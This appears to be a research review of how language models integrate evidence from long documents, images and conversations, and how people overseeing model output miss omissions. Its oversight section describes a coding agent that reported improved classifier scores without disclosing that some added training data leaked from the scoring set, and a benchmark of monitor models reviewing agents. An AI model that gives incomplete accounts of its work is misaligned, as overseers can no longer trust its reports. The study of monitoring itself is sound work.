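Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned that idea into a formula:

combined preference = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

Every term except the weights is in log-odds, with positive numbers favouring the answer supported by the text and negative numbers favouring the answer supported by the image. Suppose the question is about the colour of the sky, which the passage describes as grey and the picture shows as blue. The researchers measured the model's preference between "grey" and "blue" with neither source, which gives the prior. They then measured it with each source alone and subtracted the prior to get the strength of that source's evidence. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so when both weights equal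 1, the formula is the good reader's calculation for two independent sources.

A model can follow the text even if it gives images more weight. Suppose the text evidence is +3 with a weight of 0.8, the image evidence is −2 with a weight of 1.0, and the prior is 0. The total is 2.4 − 2.0 = +0.4, which means a probability of about 60% for the text's answer. If the passage were vaguer and its evidence fell to +2, the total with the same weights would be −0.4, and the model would follow the image.

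To test the formula, Barua and colleagues used 2,765 conflicting passage-image pairs, covering scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six levels and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from none to all, which made 36 combinations. They fitted the formula's weights for four small open models using only combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then used the formula to predict the models' preferences on new examples with both sources degraded.

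It accounted for 69% of the variation (R²) in Gemma3-4B's preferences and 80–86% in the other three models'. A rule that follows the more confident source accounted for only 45–61%, so the models do seem to blend the two. Letting each source change the effect of the other barely improved the predictions. The weights also carried over when the researchers covered parts of the images instead of blurring them, and made the passages less informative instead of replacing words.

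On undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, largely because the test used passages that state their answers outright, while a model has to interpret an image. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images, which offset some of that advantage. After this weighting, Qwen3.5-4B's text evidence was slightly weaker than its image evidence on scanned documents, but almost twice as strong on real-world scenes. The same model can therefore look biased towards images in one study and towards text in another.

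This is a plausible explanation of the earlier disagreement, but Barua and colleagues tested it only in part. Two of their three sets of conflicting passages came from Deng's study, and one of the larger models they checked, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was among Hua's four. They didn't fit the formula to any of Deng's models, or to InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, the two that favoured images in Hua's experiment. The formula also has no term for an instruction to report only the caption, which was central to that experiment. It measures the strength of a source by how far that source, given alone, moves the model's answer. A false caption that easily changes the answer therefore counts as strong evidence, and the weights can look balanced. So the explanation predicts which source a model will follow, but it can't show that the model judged either source's reliability correctly.

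A larger gap is that Barua and colleagues tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters and no closed commercial models. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests with conflicting video and sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than small open models, which gives some reason to expect that larger models weigh sources differently. Barua and colleagues' method is hard to apply to closed models because it requires the exact probabilities of particular answers, which developers may not provide.

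The formula also covers only two sources and treats them as independent. The supplier file has a log, a delivery note, an email and a photograph. The log may be a copy of the note, and adding a term for each document would then count the same evidence twice. The same problem can arise between text and images. A caption by someone who saw only the photograph should add almost nothing once the photograph is in the file, but a statement from an inspector who saw the crates on the day is separate evidence and should count even if it contradicts the photograph. A test could attribute the same sentence to the inspector in one run and to the caption writer in another, and check whether the model's answer changes.

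## Choosing how to give the evidence to the model

The reviewer can choose what her model receives, in what order and over how many steps, though she can't change how it weighs a photograph against a log. She can supply the whole file, search it first, split it into parts, or let the model search it with code. Shorter inputs cost less and dilute the model's attention less, but they are more likely to lack something the answer depends on.

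### The whole file or selected passages

Putting the whole file in the prompt, followed by the question, supplies all the evidence in one step. The model then has every piece in its exact wording and context, and nobody has to know in advance which pieces matter. However, accuracy falls as the prompt gets longer, especially when the file contains many similar documents.

With retrieval, software cuts the file into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the question, and gives the model the top few. The model gets the original wording of these passages without the text around them, and the search leaves out anything that doesn't resemble the question.

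*VistaTree* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a model the full PDF with letting it search a tree of summaries and open only the pages it chose. The test used 135 documents, with about half of the evidence in tables, figures or page layout. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67.6 out of 100 with the full PDF and 56.8 with search. The full PDF took about 109,000 input tokens per question, and search took about 29,000. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, that input would cost roughly $1.09 with the full PDF and $0.29 with search. A small local model wrote the summaries, so a better index might narrow the gap in scores.

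A shorter input helps only if it contains the right pages. On 832 of the same questions, the small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 60.9 when given only the pages that held the evidence, 52.9 when given a 40-page stretch around them, and 45.6 when it had to find the pages through the summaries.

Retrieving more passages helps less than choosing the right ones. On a second set of documents, Cheng and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 26,000 tokens, and the score rose only from 38.1 to 40.4. The same model scored 58.1 when it was given the right pages directly. In a sample of 30 documents, the search with the larger limit covered 99.5% of the evidence pages, but the share of passages that came from those pages fell from 15.2% to 3.5%. A page counted as covered even if the search had returned the wrong part of it.

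Another way to shorten an input is to prune it by deleting the words that a program rates as least informative. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) compared pruning with retrieval for models that repair software. Retrieval often missed the files that needed editing, though it left the text intact. Pruning kept those files but altered text that the edit had to quote exactly. The study recommends choosing whole files carefully and, if the input is still too long, cutting whole lines. The same advice makes sense for contracts, where deleting "provided" could make a conditional extension unconditional.

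If the supplier file fits in the context window, the reviewer should therefore start by giving the model the whole file. Her question depends on a photograph that a search for "delivery deadline" would probably miss, and the 80 cents she would save by searching isn't worth the risk of a wrong answer.

### Reordering, quoting and replaying the evidence

Reordering keeps all the text but moves the most relevant documents to where the model uses them best. Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Basin* that models give more attention to documents at the start and end of a list than to those in the middle. Their method, AttnRank, uses a small calibration set to measure which positions get the most attention from a model, then puts the most relevant documents there. If a model attends most to both ends, five documents ranked from A (most relevant) to E might go in the order A, C, E,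 D, B. Yi and colleagues report substantial improvements in ten models, without retraining, on tasks that include multi-hop questions.

Reordering the evidence should help most with models that have a strong position effect, and large recent models show little position effect in English on short inputs. It also depends on the ranking, so a photograph that a search ranks as irrelevant would end up in the worst place. Reordering can also remove information about chronology. If the email comes before the contract it amends, the model has to work out from the dates which one came later, so each document should keep its date.

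Asking the model to quote its evidence before answering is easier. The reviewer tells it to copy out every passage that bears on the question, say where each one comes from, describe any relevant pictures, and only then answer. The full file stays in the prompt, and the quotes put the evidence next to the answer. Du and colleagues report that GPT-4o improved by up to 4% on one benchmark when it recited the evidence first. Small multimodal models improved much more in *Compose and Fuse* when a separate prompt made them list the facts. A program can check that each quote appears in the file, but it can't identify relevant passages the model left out.

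*ReContext* automates the choice of quotes in open models:

1. The model reads the file and the question, and software records how much attention the last few tokens of the prompt give to each token in the file.
2. The software finds the sentences that contain the highest-scoring tokens and copies them between the file and the question.
3. The model reads the longer prompt, and the software adds any newly selected sentences. After a small, fixed number of rounds, the model answers with the whole file still in place.

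Repeating the selection is meant to help find linked evidence. Once the email's condition about sealed crates is placed next to the question, the next round may select a line about how the pumps arrived.

On inputs of 128,000 tokens, with extended reasoning switched off, this raised the average accuracy of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from 24% to 30%. The gains were smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions were written to need two passages. Accuracy there rose by 8, 2 and 1 points in the three models, compared with 26, 15 and 1 on TriviaQA. Replaying therefore seems to help small models find evidence more than it helps them combine it. The method needs access to attention weights, which users of closed models usually lack. They can get a similar prompt by asking the model for quotes, pasting them in before the question and asking again.

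### Splitting the input and merging the results

When a file is too long for the context window, a common method is to split it, ask a model to summarise or answer from each part, and merge the results in a final call. Each call gets a short input, and the calls for different parts can run at the same time. But only the final call can combine evidence from different parts, and it receives only the summaries or answers.

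Suppose software splits a file into 20 equal parts and two linked pieces of evidence fall at random. A single call receives both pieces only 5% of the time. The four pieces of the supplier question all land in the same part with probability (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, and land in four different parts 73% of the time. Related material tends to cluster in real files, which improves these odds, but a photograph may still be far from the related text on page 12 of a contract.

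The summaries must therefore preserve the link. Suppose the contractual deadline and the delivery date each have a 95% chance of being kept, but the condition about crates and the state of the pumps each have only a 50% chance, because each looks like a minor detail without the other. If these chances are independent, all four pieces reach the final call 23% of the time (0.95² × 0.5²). If every call included the question and each piece had a 90% chance of being kept, all four would reach the final call 66% of the time.

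A second pass would help more. In the first pass, the model can list conditions, exceptions and cross-references. In the second, it can reread every part with questions based on that list, such as whether anything there shows how the pumps were packed.

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a system with a related second pass. A model extracts claims from chunks of about 3,500 characters, then rereads each whole document with those claims in view, looking for conclusions that emerge only from several parts together. Later steps group the claims into themes and add back any that the synthesis left out. In a demonstration on 152 documents about industrial policy, the system extracted more than 17,500 claims. Morrissey has not yet compared it with other methods. The second pass works on one document at a time, so it wouldn't by itself connect an email to a photograph in another file.

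Summaries are safer as an index to the source pages than as a replacement for them. In VistaTree, the model uses summaries only to choose which pages to open, then answers from those pages. Even so, the small model scored 38.5 on the second set of documents when it had to work down from broad topics to narrow ones, compared with 43.2 when it could see all the lowest-level summaries at once. A vague summary near the top can make the model miss everything below it. Rewriting each summary to distinguish it from its neighbours, for instance by adding the dose group to two sections both labelled "liver function test results", improved both versions slightly.

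### Letting the model search with code

A model can also decide for itself how to search and divide the input. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe a system in which the main model never receives the whole text:

1. Software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words.
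2. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example to print a passage or find every line that mentions pumps.
3. The code can call a model on any slice of the text, thousands of times if necessary, and store the answers.
4. The main model receives the beginning of whatever the code prints, and writes more code until it has an answer.

This preserves the exact text and works on inputs far longer than the context window. But the main model loses the overview, because it can connect two passages only if its code brings them together. The published version also accepts only text, so someone would have to describe the photograph first.

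These are some of the scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls on slices. The code questions used inputs of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens, and the 1,000 documents totaled 6–11 million tokens. The Oolong inputs had 131,000 tokens for counting and 32,000 for pairs.

| Method | Questions about code | Search in 1,000 documents | Oolong counting | Oolong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
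| Whole input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session, no calls on slices | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Python session, with calls on slices | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero when given the whole input only because 6 million tokens don't fit in its context window. In searches across many documents, the ordinary coding agent did as well as the recursive system, so most of the benefit there comes from keeping the text outside the prompt rather than from recursion.

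Calls on slices of the input matter when the model has to interpret every entry. Without them, the model relied on keywords for the counting questions and did worse than when it read the input directly. The gain from 44 to 56 on those questions is uncertain, because with only 50 questions each score has a margin of about 14 points. The gain on the pair questions, which ask for every pair of entries that meets some condition, is too large to be chance. Once the calls have labelled the entries, a simple loop can form the pairs without error. The score of 0.1 for direct reading may partly reflect the difficulty of writing out a very long list rather than a failure to combine entries.

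The recursive system cost an average of $0.43 per counting question, against $0.14 for direct reading. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run was cheaper than a direct call, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average.

The method can also make a strong model worse. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models, on 20 questions each. On Oolong inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the input directly and 60.0 with the recursive system. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1, but it had scored 0 because its answers, though correct, were in the wrong format. On a simple search for one hidden phrase, both models were perfect without the system and scored 85 and 90 with it. DeepSeek's average time on that task rose from 3.6 to 89 seconds. Letting the calls start their own Python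 sessions lowered scores further or left them unchanged, although the same change raised GPT-5's score on pairs from 58.0 to 65.5.

Some of those failures came from the surrounding software and formatting, which developers can fix. Newer comparisons still have to allow for such details. *Realize What Matters* (2026) tested a code-writing agent on CorpusQA and raised the agent's step limit from the default 20 to 60 because 20 was often too few. A user who lets a model search with code should check whether it finished or ran out of steps.

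This is probably the best option for the lawyer counting complaints in ten years of letters, because the model can judge each letter separately and use Python to add up the results. It is less suited to the supplier file, which fits in the context window and contains connections that the reviewer may not know how to search for.

### Evidence that arrives over many turns

The reviewer might ask about the pumps on Monday, find the email on Tuesday and receive the photograph on Friday. By then the conversation contains the model's earlier answers as well as the evidence.

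In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how accuracy changes when tasks that models could do in one go are revealed one piece at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered three hours and must then change its answer to five.

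Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower in the step-by-step version. Every model did worse on every task, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were among the strongest at the time. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The only task with long documents was to summarize about twenty of them with citations, and GPT-4.1's score on it fell from 26.5 to 13.3.

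Most of the loss was in reliability. When the researchers ran the same task ten times, the gap between good and bad runs averaged about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and build on their own mistakes. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, a conversational version of "lost in the middle".

Two ways of repeating the evidence helped, but neither came close to giving everything at once. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

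| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Once the reviewer has the photograph, she should therefore open a new conversation and give the model the clause, the email, the log and the photograph together. If she repeated them in the old conversation, Monday's wrong answer would still be in the prompt.

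Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, isolated the effect of keeping a model's own replies in the prompt. On 48 short mathematics tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when the prompt held only the user's messages and 69% when it also held the model's earlier replies. Mistral-7B's score fell from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, a drop that could be due to chance.

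A second experiment ran for 100 turns. In one scenario, the user reports deliveries and transfers between warehouses and asks after each turn how much stock is where. With the full conversation in the prompt, the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. With an exact summary of the current stock instead, accuracy after turn 20 was 65–71%. Increasing difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop, because in conversations that stayed easy throughout, the models scored 10–14% after turn 20 with the full history and 82–86% with the summary.

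A program produced that summary and ensured it was correct, so a model's own notes would probably help less. The summary also shortened the prompt, removed the old replies and corrected past errors at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered. GPT-4o-mini's replies showed no sign that its accuracy was collapsing. As it did, the model's repeated answers to the same question became slightly more similar in wording, and its reasoning remained about as coherent.

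The models in the long experiment were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all well behind current ones. Şenol tried to include a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for it in a preliminary single-turn test. That test doesn't show how it would perform after 100 turns. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing the original request, but gives no score for this. The size of the loss in current leading models is therefore unknown. The remedy is to keep a short record outside the conversation and send it with each new question, which takes little effort. The record should include unresolved conditions, such as "extended to 15 March if the crates were sealed; packing not yet known".

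### Compaction, notes and searchable logs

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools, can fill a context window with their own work. The usual solution is compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. This frees up space but discards details before anyone knows whether they will matter. The losses also accumulate, so a detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

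With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative to compaction in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI says compaction can lose information about why an earlier fix failed or how a component behaves. With the alternative, which began as an experimental option, the model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI has not published a score that isolates the feature's effect.

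*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a similar design called GrepMem. The software copies every message, tool result and summary word for word into a plain text log. After the first compaction, the agent can search the log for the original text using grep, a standard program that returns lines matching a pattern.

An agent can use such a log to recover details missing from a bad summary, but only if something prompts it to search. The note "deadline extended to 15 March" gives it no reason to look for a condition, while "extended, subject to packing" does. Even then, a search for "crates" would miss an entry that mentions only pallets. It therefore helps to instruct the agent to record every condition and exception in its notes, along with several search terms that would find the original entry.

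### Teaching models to combine evidence

Training data may explain why combining evidence is harder for models than finding it, though most users can't retrain a model as developers can. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 examples from each of seven datasets used to train models to answer questions about long documents. A program traced every sentence of each answer to the passages that supported it.

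The median answer drew on five passages, and on average the evidence came from only 12% of the sections the program had divided a document into. The amount of evidence grew roughly as document length to the power of 0.15, so answers about a document ten times as long used only about 1.4 times as much evidence. In 43% of the examples, the answer contained no intermediate reasoning, and 23% of reasoning steps didn't follow from their evidence. A model trained on this data would get much more practice at finding a few passages in a long document than at combining many.

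Chen and colleagues then generated their own training data. A model wrote questions that took several steps and several parts of a document to answer, and the program rejected answers that were incomplete or poorly supported. They also put several questions about the same document into one training example, which raised the share of the document that was used to 52%. After training on 2,048 of these examples, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 57.9 on six long-input benchmarks, compared with 54.7 after training on the best of the seven older datasets. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.6, compared with 45.9.

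Better data of any kind might have produced some of that gain. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers selected different examples from the same pool, varying only how much evidence and reasoning the answers contained. The model trained on the richer selection scored 1.2 points higher. The effect is modest, but it is the best evidence here that training on scattered evidence helps in itself.

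In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training makes the better answers more likely. Their 14,069 questions cover three skills: finding evidence, combining it, and reasoning over long inputs. One question asks which of several basketball players was youngest when he first won a championship. The documents don't state the players' ages, so the model must work out each one by subtracting the birth year from the winning year, then compare them. Other questions scatter the numbers from a difficult mathematics problem through unrelated text.

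The reward depends only on the final answer. For most questions, it is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. A model could exploit this on the basketball question by naming every player, so for questions of that kind another model judges the answer instead. The training method then scores each of eight attempts against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

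If two attempts out of eight are right, the right ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. The researchers therefore kept only questions that a test model answered correctly in some but not all of four tries.

Training raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 7.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 3.2 for Qwen3-8B and 6.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On AA-LCR, which tests models on questions about sets of real reports, the gains were 10.5, 5.8 and 7.3 points. On GraphWalks, where the model follows links through a list, scores changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The training seems to have helped the models work with documents much more than it helped them trace long chains.

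Xu and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of question are necessary, but their figures don't clearly support this. In a shorter training run, the full mixture averaged 57.6, while finding and reasoning questions without any about combining evidence averaged 57.5. An extra reward for reasoning that another model judged coherent lowered the average to 56.3. That judge had no list of the correct evidence, so rewarding a model for using the right passages could still help.

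Both studies trained small open models. Leading developers may already use similar data, so these gains don't show how much the same training would improve GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Matching the method to the question

The right way to supply evidence depends mainly on how many pieces the answer needs and whether the user knows how to search for them.

| Kind of question | How to supply the evidence | What to watch for |
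|---|---|---|
| One fact, such as the delivery date in a clause | Retrieval, or the whole document if it is short | A similar passage from another draft or contract |
| A few linked pieces in a file that fits in the window | The whole file, with quotes and descriptions of pictures before the answer | A piece that the model never quotes |
| A few linked pieces in a collection too large for the window | Repeated searches that open whole documents, with each condition prompting a new search | A search that stops after the first plausible answer |
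| A count or comparison across hundreds of records | Code that calls a model on each record and does the arithmetic | Wrong labels, skipped records and runaway costs |
| An overview of the claims in a large collection | Splitting and merging, with a second pass over whole documents and a list of omitted claims | Exceptions and minority views that the summaries drop |
| Evidence that arrives over days or many turns | A short record outside the conversation, then a new prompt with all the evidence | Errors in the record and conditions it leaves out |
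| A long task that overflows the window | Notes plus a searchable log of the original text | Notes that give no hint of what is missing |

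## Where people depend on a model's synthesis to oversee

The reviewer can still open the supplier file and look at the photograph herself, but many people who rely on a model have no practical way to check its sources. A doctor taking over a patient may have ten minutes to read hundreds of notes, and someone responsible for an AI agent may have a week of its logs to review. They ask a model because they haven't read the sources, which also makes it hard for them to notice what its answer leaves out.

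### Why a missing connection is hard to see

Suppose the model tells the reviewer that an email of 20 February offered a new deadline of 15 March, and that the pumps arrived on 12 March. Both statements are true, and she can check each in a minute. If the model had given the arrival date as 21 March, she could catch the mistake by checking the warehouse log. But the answer doesn't mention the photograph, so she could verify every sentence without ever looking at it.

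The work of checking differs in the same way. Checking a summary's 20 statements takes 20 look-ups, however long the file is. Someone has to go through the file to find out whether the summary lacks an important fact. To find out whether it lacks a connection, they have to consider which documents bear on each other, and 300 documents make 44,850 pairs. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about medical summaries, where a checker can test each claim against the record but has no claim to test when something has been left out.

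Reviewers are slow to learn from experience how often a model goes wrong. Suppose that 4 of a model's 100 reports contain a false statement and another 6 miss a connection. A reviewer who catches 3 of the false statements and 1 of the missed connections will think the model goes wrong 4% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. If a new version made half as many false statements but missed twice as many connections, and she caught the same share of each, she would find three or four errors per 100 reports. The new version would seem at least as good to her, although it would go wrong 14% of the time.

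Overseers relied on other people's syntheses long before AI. Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026) interviewed 13 people in Swiss animal research and its oversight for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*. Those in regulatory and supervisory work mostly reviewed evidence that applicants or junior researchers had assembled. Participants valued AI for finding and extracting evidence but were more cautious about letting it interpret evidence or judge its quality.

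### Reviewing the work of AI agents

In one test case, a coding agent tried several versions of a classifier and recommended the one that got 90 of 120 examples right, against 86 for the original. It reported the scores accurately but didn't mention that 8 of the 80 training examples it had added came from the data used for scoring, so the improvement might not be real. The records contained all the information needed to find this problem, but someone had to connect the score to where the added examples came from.

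*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adapts this case and four others from documented problems. With a review tool, the agent traced the added examples, told the user about the leak and kept the original classifier. The researchers ran each case only once with the tool and once without, so the cases illustrate the failure but don't show how often the tool prevents it.

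For measurement they built AgentMonBench, published in October 2026. It tests monitors, which are models that review an agent's work and tell the user which decisions to check. Its three parts each contain 100 examples from software engineering:

- **SpecGAP.** The researchers delete four or five requirements from a task document, such as the rule for scoring unanswered questions. The code still follows them, and the monitor has to find the behaviour that the document no longer specifies.
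- **SilentSwap.** The document stays intact, but five behaviours in the code now differ from it. For example, a scoring program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. The software's existing tests still pass.
- **FeedbackTrace.** The monitor reads a real session between a user and an agent, up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to name the decision that the user should have been asked about and cite the evidence for it.

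#### How the evidence graph works

Sun and colleagues also tested a way of organising the input, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program builds it by fixed rules, without calling a model:

1. The program cuts the input into small units, such as a statement of code, a paragraph of the agent's reply, or a tool call with its result. It records where each one came from.
2. It groups the units that belong to one activity. In code, a group holds a condition, an operation and a result. In a log, it holds the user's request, the agent's actions and its response.
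3. It gathers these groups by function or task and links them where the connection is explicit, for instance where one function calls another or a later task cites an earlier one.
4. It presents the graph alongside the original text. For code, it ranks the files by how well they match the task document, the monitor picks some, and the program adds whatever is one link away. For a log, it lays out the activities task by task.

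Rules like these can follow a function call but not an unstated connection, such as the one between the photograph and the email.

Eight models served as monitors, with extended reasoning off or set to low. This table gives their scores out of 100 without and with the graph. Without the graph, they could search and read the code, or read the session in its original order.

| Monitor | Unstated behaviour found (SpecGAP) | Changed code located (SilentSwap) | Change described correctly (SilentSwap) | Decision identified (FeedbackTrace) | Right evidence cited (FeedbackTrace) |
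|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 → 32.6 | 40.3 → 45.5 | 26.8 → 28.8 | 46.0 → 48.5 | 53 → 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5 → 39.2 | 41.7 → 62.3 | 58.3 → 60.3 | 51.3 → 50.8 | 54 → 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 → 50.5 | 46.4 → 67.1 | 59.8 → 59.8 | 48.0 → 49.3 | 55 → 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.8 → 33.1 | 29.4 → 42.5 | 22.3 → 26.8 | 37.8 → 48.0 | 48 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.6 → 37.2 | 26.2 → 49.2 | 12.5 → 15.5 | 41.5 → 48.0 | 54 → 60 |
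| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.3 → 21.8 | 28.8 → 40.8 | 13.5 → 16.0 | 25.8 → 28.0 | 34 → 37 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.4 → 55.8 | 55.5 → 68.1 | 69.0 → 73.0 | 42.0 → 50.5 | 55 → 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1 → 52.6 | 56.0 → 70.8 | 67.8 → 71.0 | 44.3 → 51.8 | 51 → 57 |

The graph helped in most comparisons, but no monitor came close to catching everything. The task was easier than real oversight in one respect, because the instructions told the monitors that each session contained a decision worth raising and that each SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes.

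#### Finding the evidence without understanding the decision

On SilentSwap, the graph raised the location score by 15 points on average, but raised the score for describing the changes by less than 3. GPT-5.6 Sol got much better at locating the altered code but didn't improve at describing what had changed. Some of this difference comes from how the answers were scored. Each location counted separately, but monitors earned nothing for their descriptions unless at least four of the five were fully correct. The location score also required the function's exact name, which appears beside the code in the graph.

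Sun and colleagues also observe that a monitor can get better at finding evidence while getting worse at interpreting the decision. In their session results, GPT-5.6 Terra cited the right evidence more often with the graph, but its rate of matching the right decision fell by half a point, which is too little to mean much on 100 sessions.

They got stronger evidence by checking the inputs of three of the monitors when they failed with the graph. The relevant code was already in the input in 74–81% of the failures on SpecGAP and 69–77% of the failures to locate a change on SilentSwap. The figure for sessions was 100%, as expected, because the input contained nearly the whole session. A better search would not have helped in any of these cases. Sun and colleagues call them failures of judgement, but some could still be failures to find the evidence, since a model can miss a line of code in its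 input.

#### Longer inputs and false alarms

Performance fell as inputs got larger. Without the graph, three monitors cited the right evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions (median about 9,500 tokens) and 42% of the longest third (median about 86,000). Their average location score on SilentSwap fell from 56 to 43 between the smallest and largest programs, and the decline on SpecGAP was smaller. The graph raised the average in every size group, by 8 to 12 points among the largest inputs. Each group had only 33 or 34 examples, and longer sessions may be harder for other reasons, so these figures are better evidence that performance falls with input size than of how much it falls.

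A separate test mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't. Without the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. The graph improved GLM-5.3's rates from 46% and 36% to 54% and 16%, but the monitor still missed nearly half of the sessions with a decision worth raising.

### What AI summaries of medical records leave out

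Many doctors already depend on such summaries. A spokesperson for Epic, which sells medical record software, said that clinicians use its AI patient summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to a January news report circulated by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026).

Discussions of the summaries' accuracy often cite two sets of figures from quite different studies: 46 omissions and 5 inventions in 147 summaries, and omissions in 47% of summaries with inventions in 42%.

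In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried Epic's summary tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024 and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 71 positive comments, 46 mentions of missing information and 5 mentions of invented or wrong information. One physician wrote that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, even though it was mentioned in a note the tool had summarised.

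These figures count the physicians' comments, since nobody systematically compared each summary with the record. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so 46 is probably an undercount for that tool. But the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits such as this one, and one summary covered just two notes. A current model with a longer context window would avoid that token limit.

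In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits, and two doctors in training compared every summary with its source. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors. However, 15 of the roughly 50 details GPT-4 invented were guesses at words that the researchers' software had removed to protect patients' privacy, a step that wouldn't happen in a hospital. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. In the worst one, GPT-4 invented a likely stroke as the cause of a patient's vertigo, when the diagnosis was migraine.

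Each of those summaries covered a single note of about 800 words, so the study shows that a model can leave out relevant facts even when it has very little text to search. It provides little evidence about how well models combine records. Omissions outnumbered inventions nine to one in the physicians' comments in one study, but were barely more common in the other study's line-by-line comparison. The second method is better for counting, so the nine-to-one ratio shouldn't be taken as typical.

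Lin and colleagues tested something closer to synthesis with a newer model. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized the course of 25 hospital stays, using all the notes written during each stay. Two experienced clinicians then reviewed up to ten possible omissions per summary that a program had flagged. On average, 5.6 omissions per summary were judged meaningful by at least one clinician. What counts as meaningful is partly a matter of opinion, and the study didn't check doctors' own summaries in the same way.

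Other evaluations also report omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a team rated 84% of 62 summaries highly for accuracy but rated 45% poorly for leaving out pertinent information. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes that software drafted from recorded visits, and a potentially serious error in 5.3%. Feedback was more favourable on 100 summaries from a discharge-summary tool in use at a Stanford hospital. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports some omissions and inaccuracies, few fabrications and a generally low risk of harm.

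Doctors' satisfaction with a summary is a poor guide to whether it brings out conflicting information. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians rated 89.7% of summaries as comprehensive, but only 62.1% as effective at bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent information. Polished text may also make readers less careful. In a trial at NYU Langone, trainee doctors edited AI drafts less than physicians' drafts, although senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Becker's Hospital Review).

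### Reviewing scientific literature

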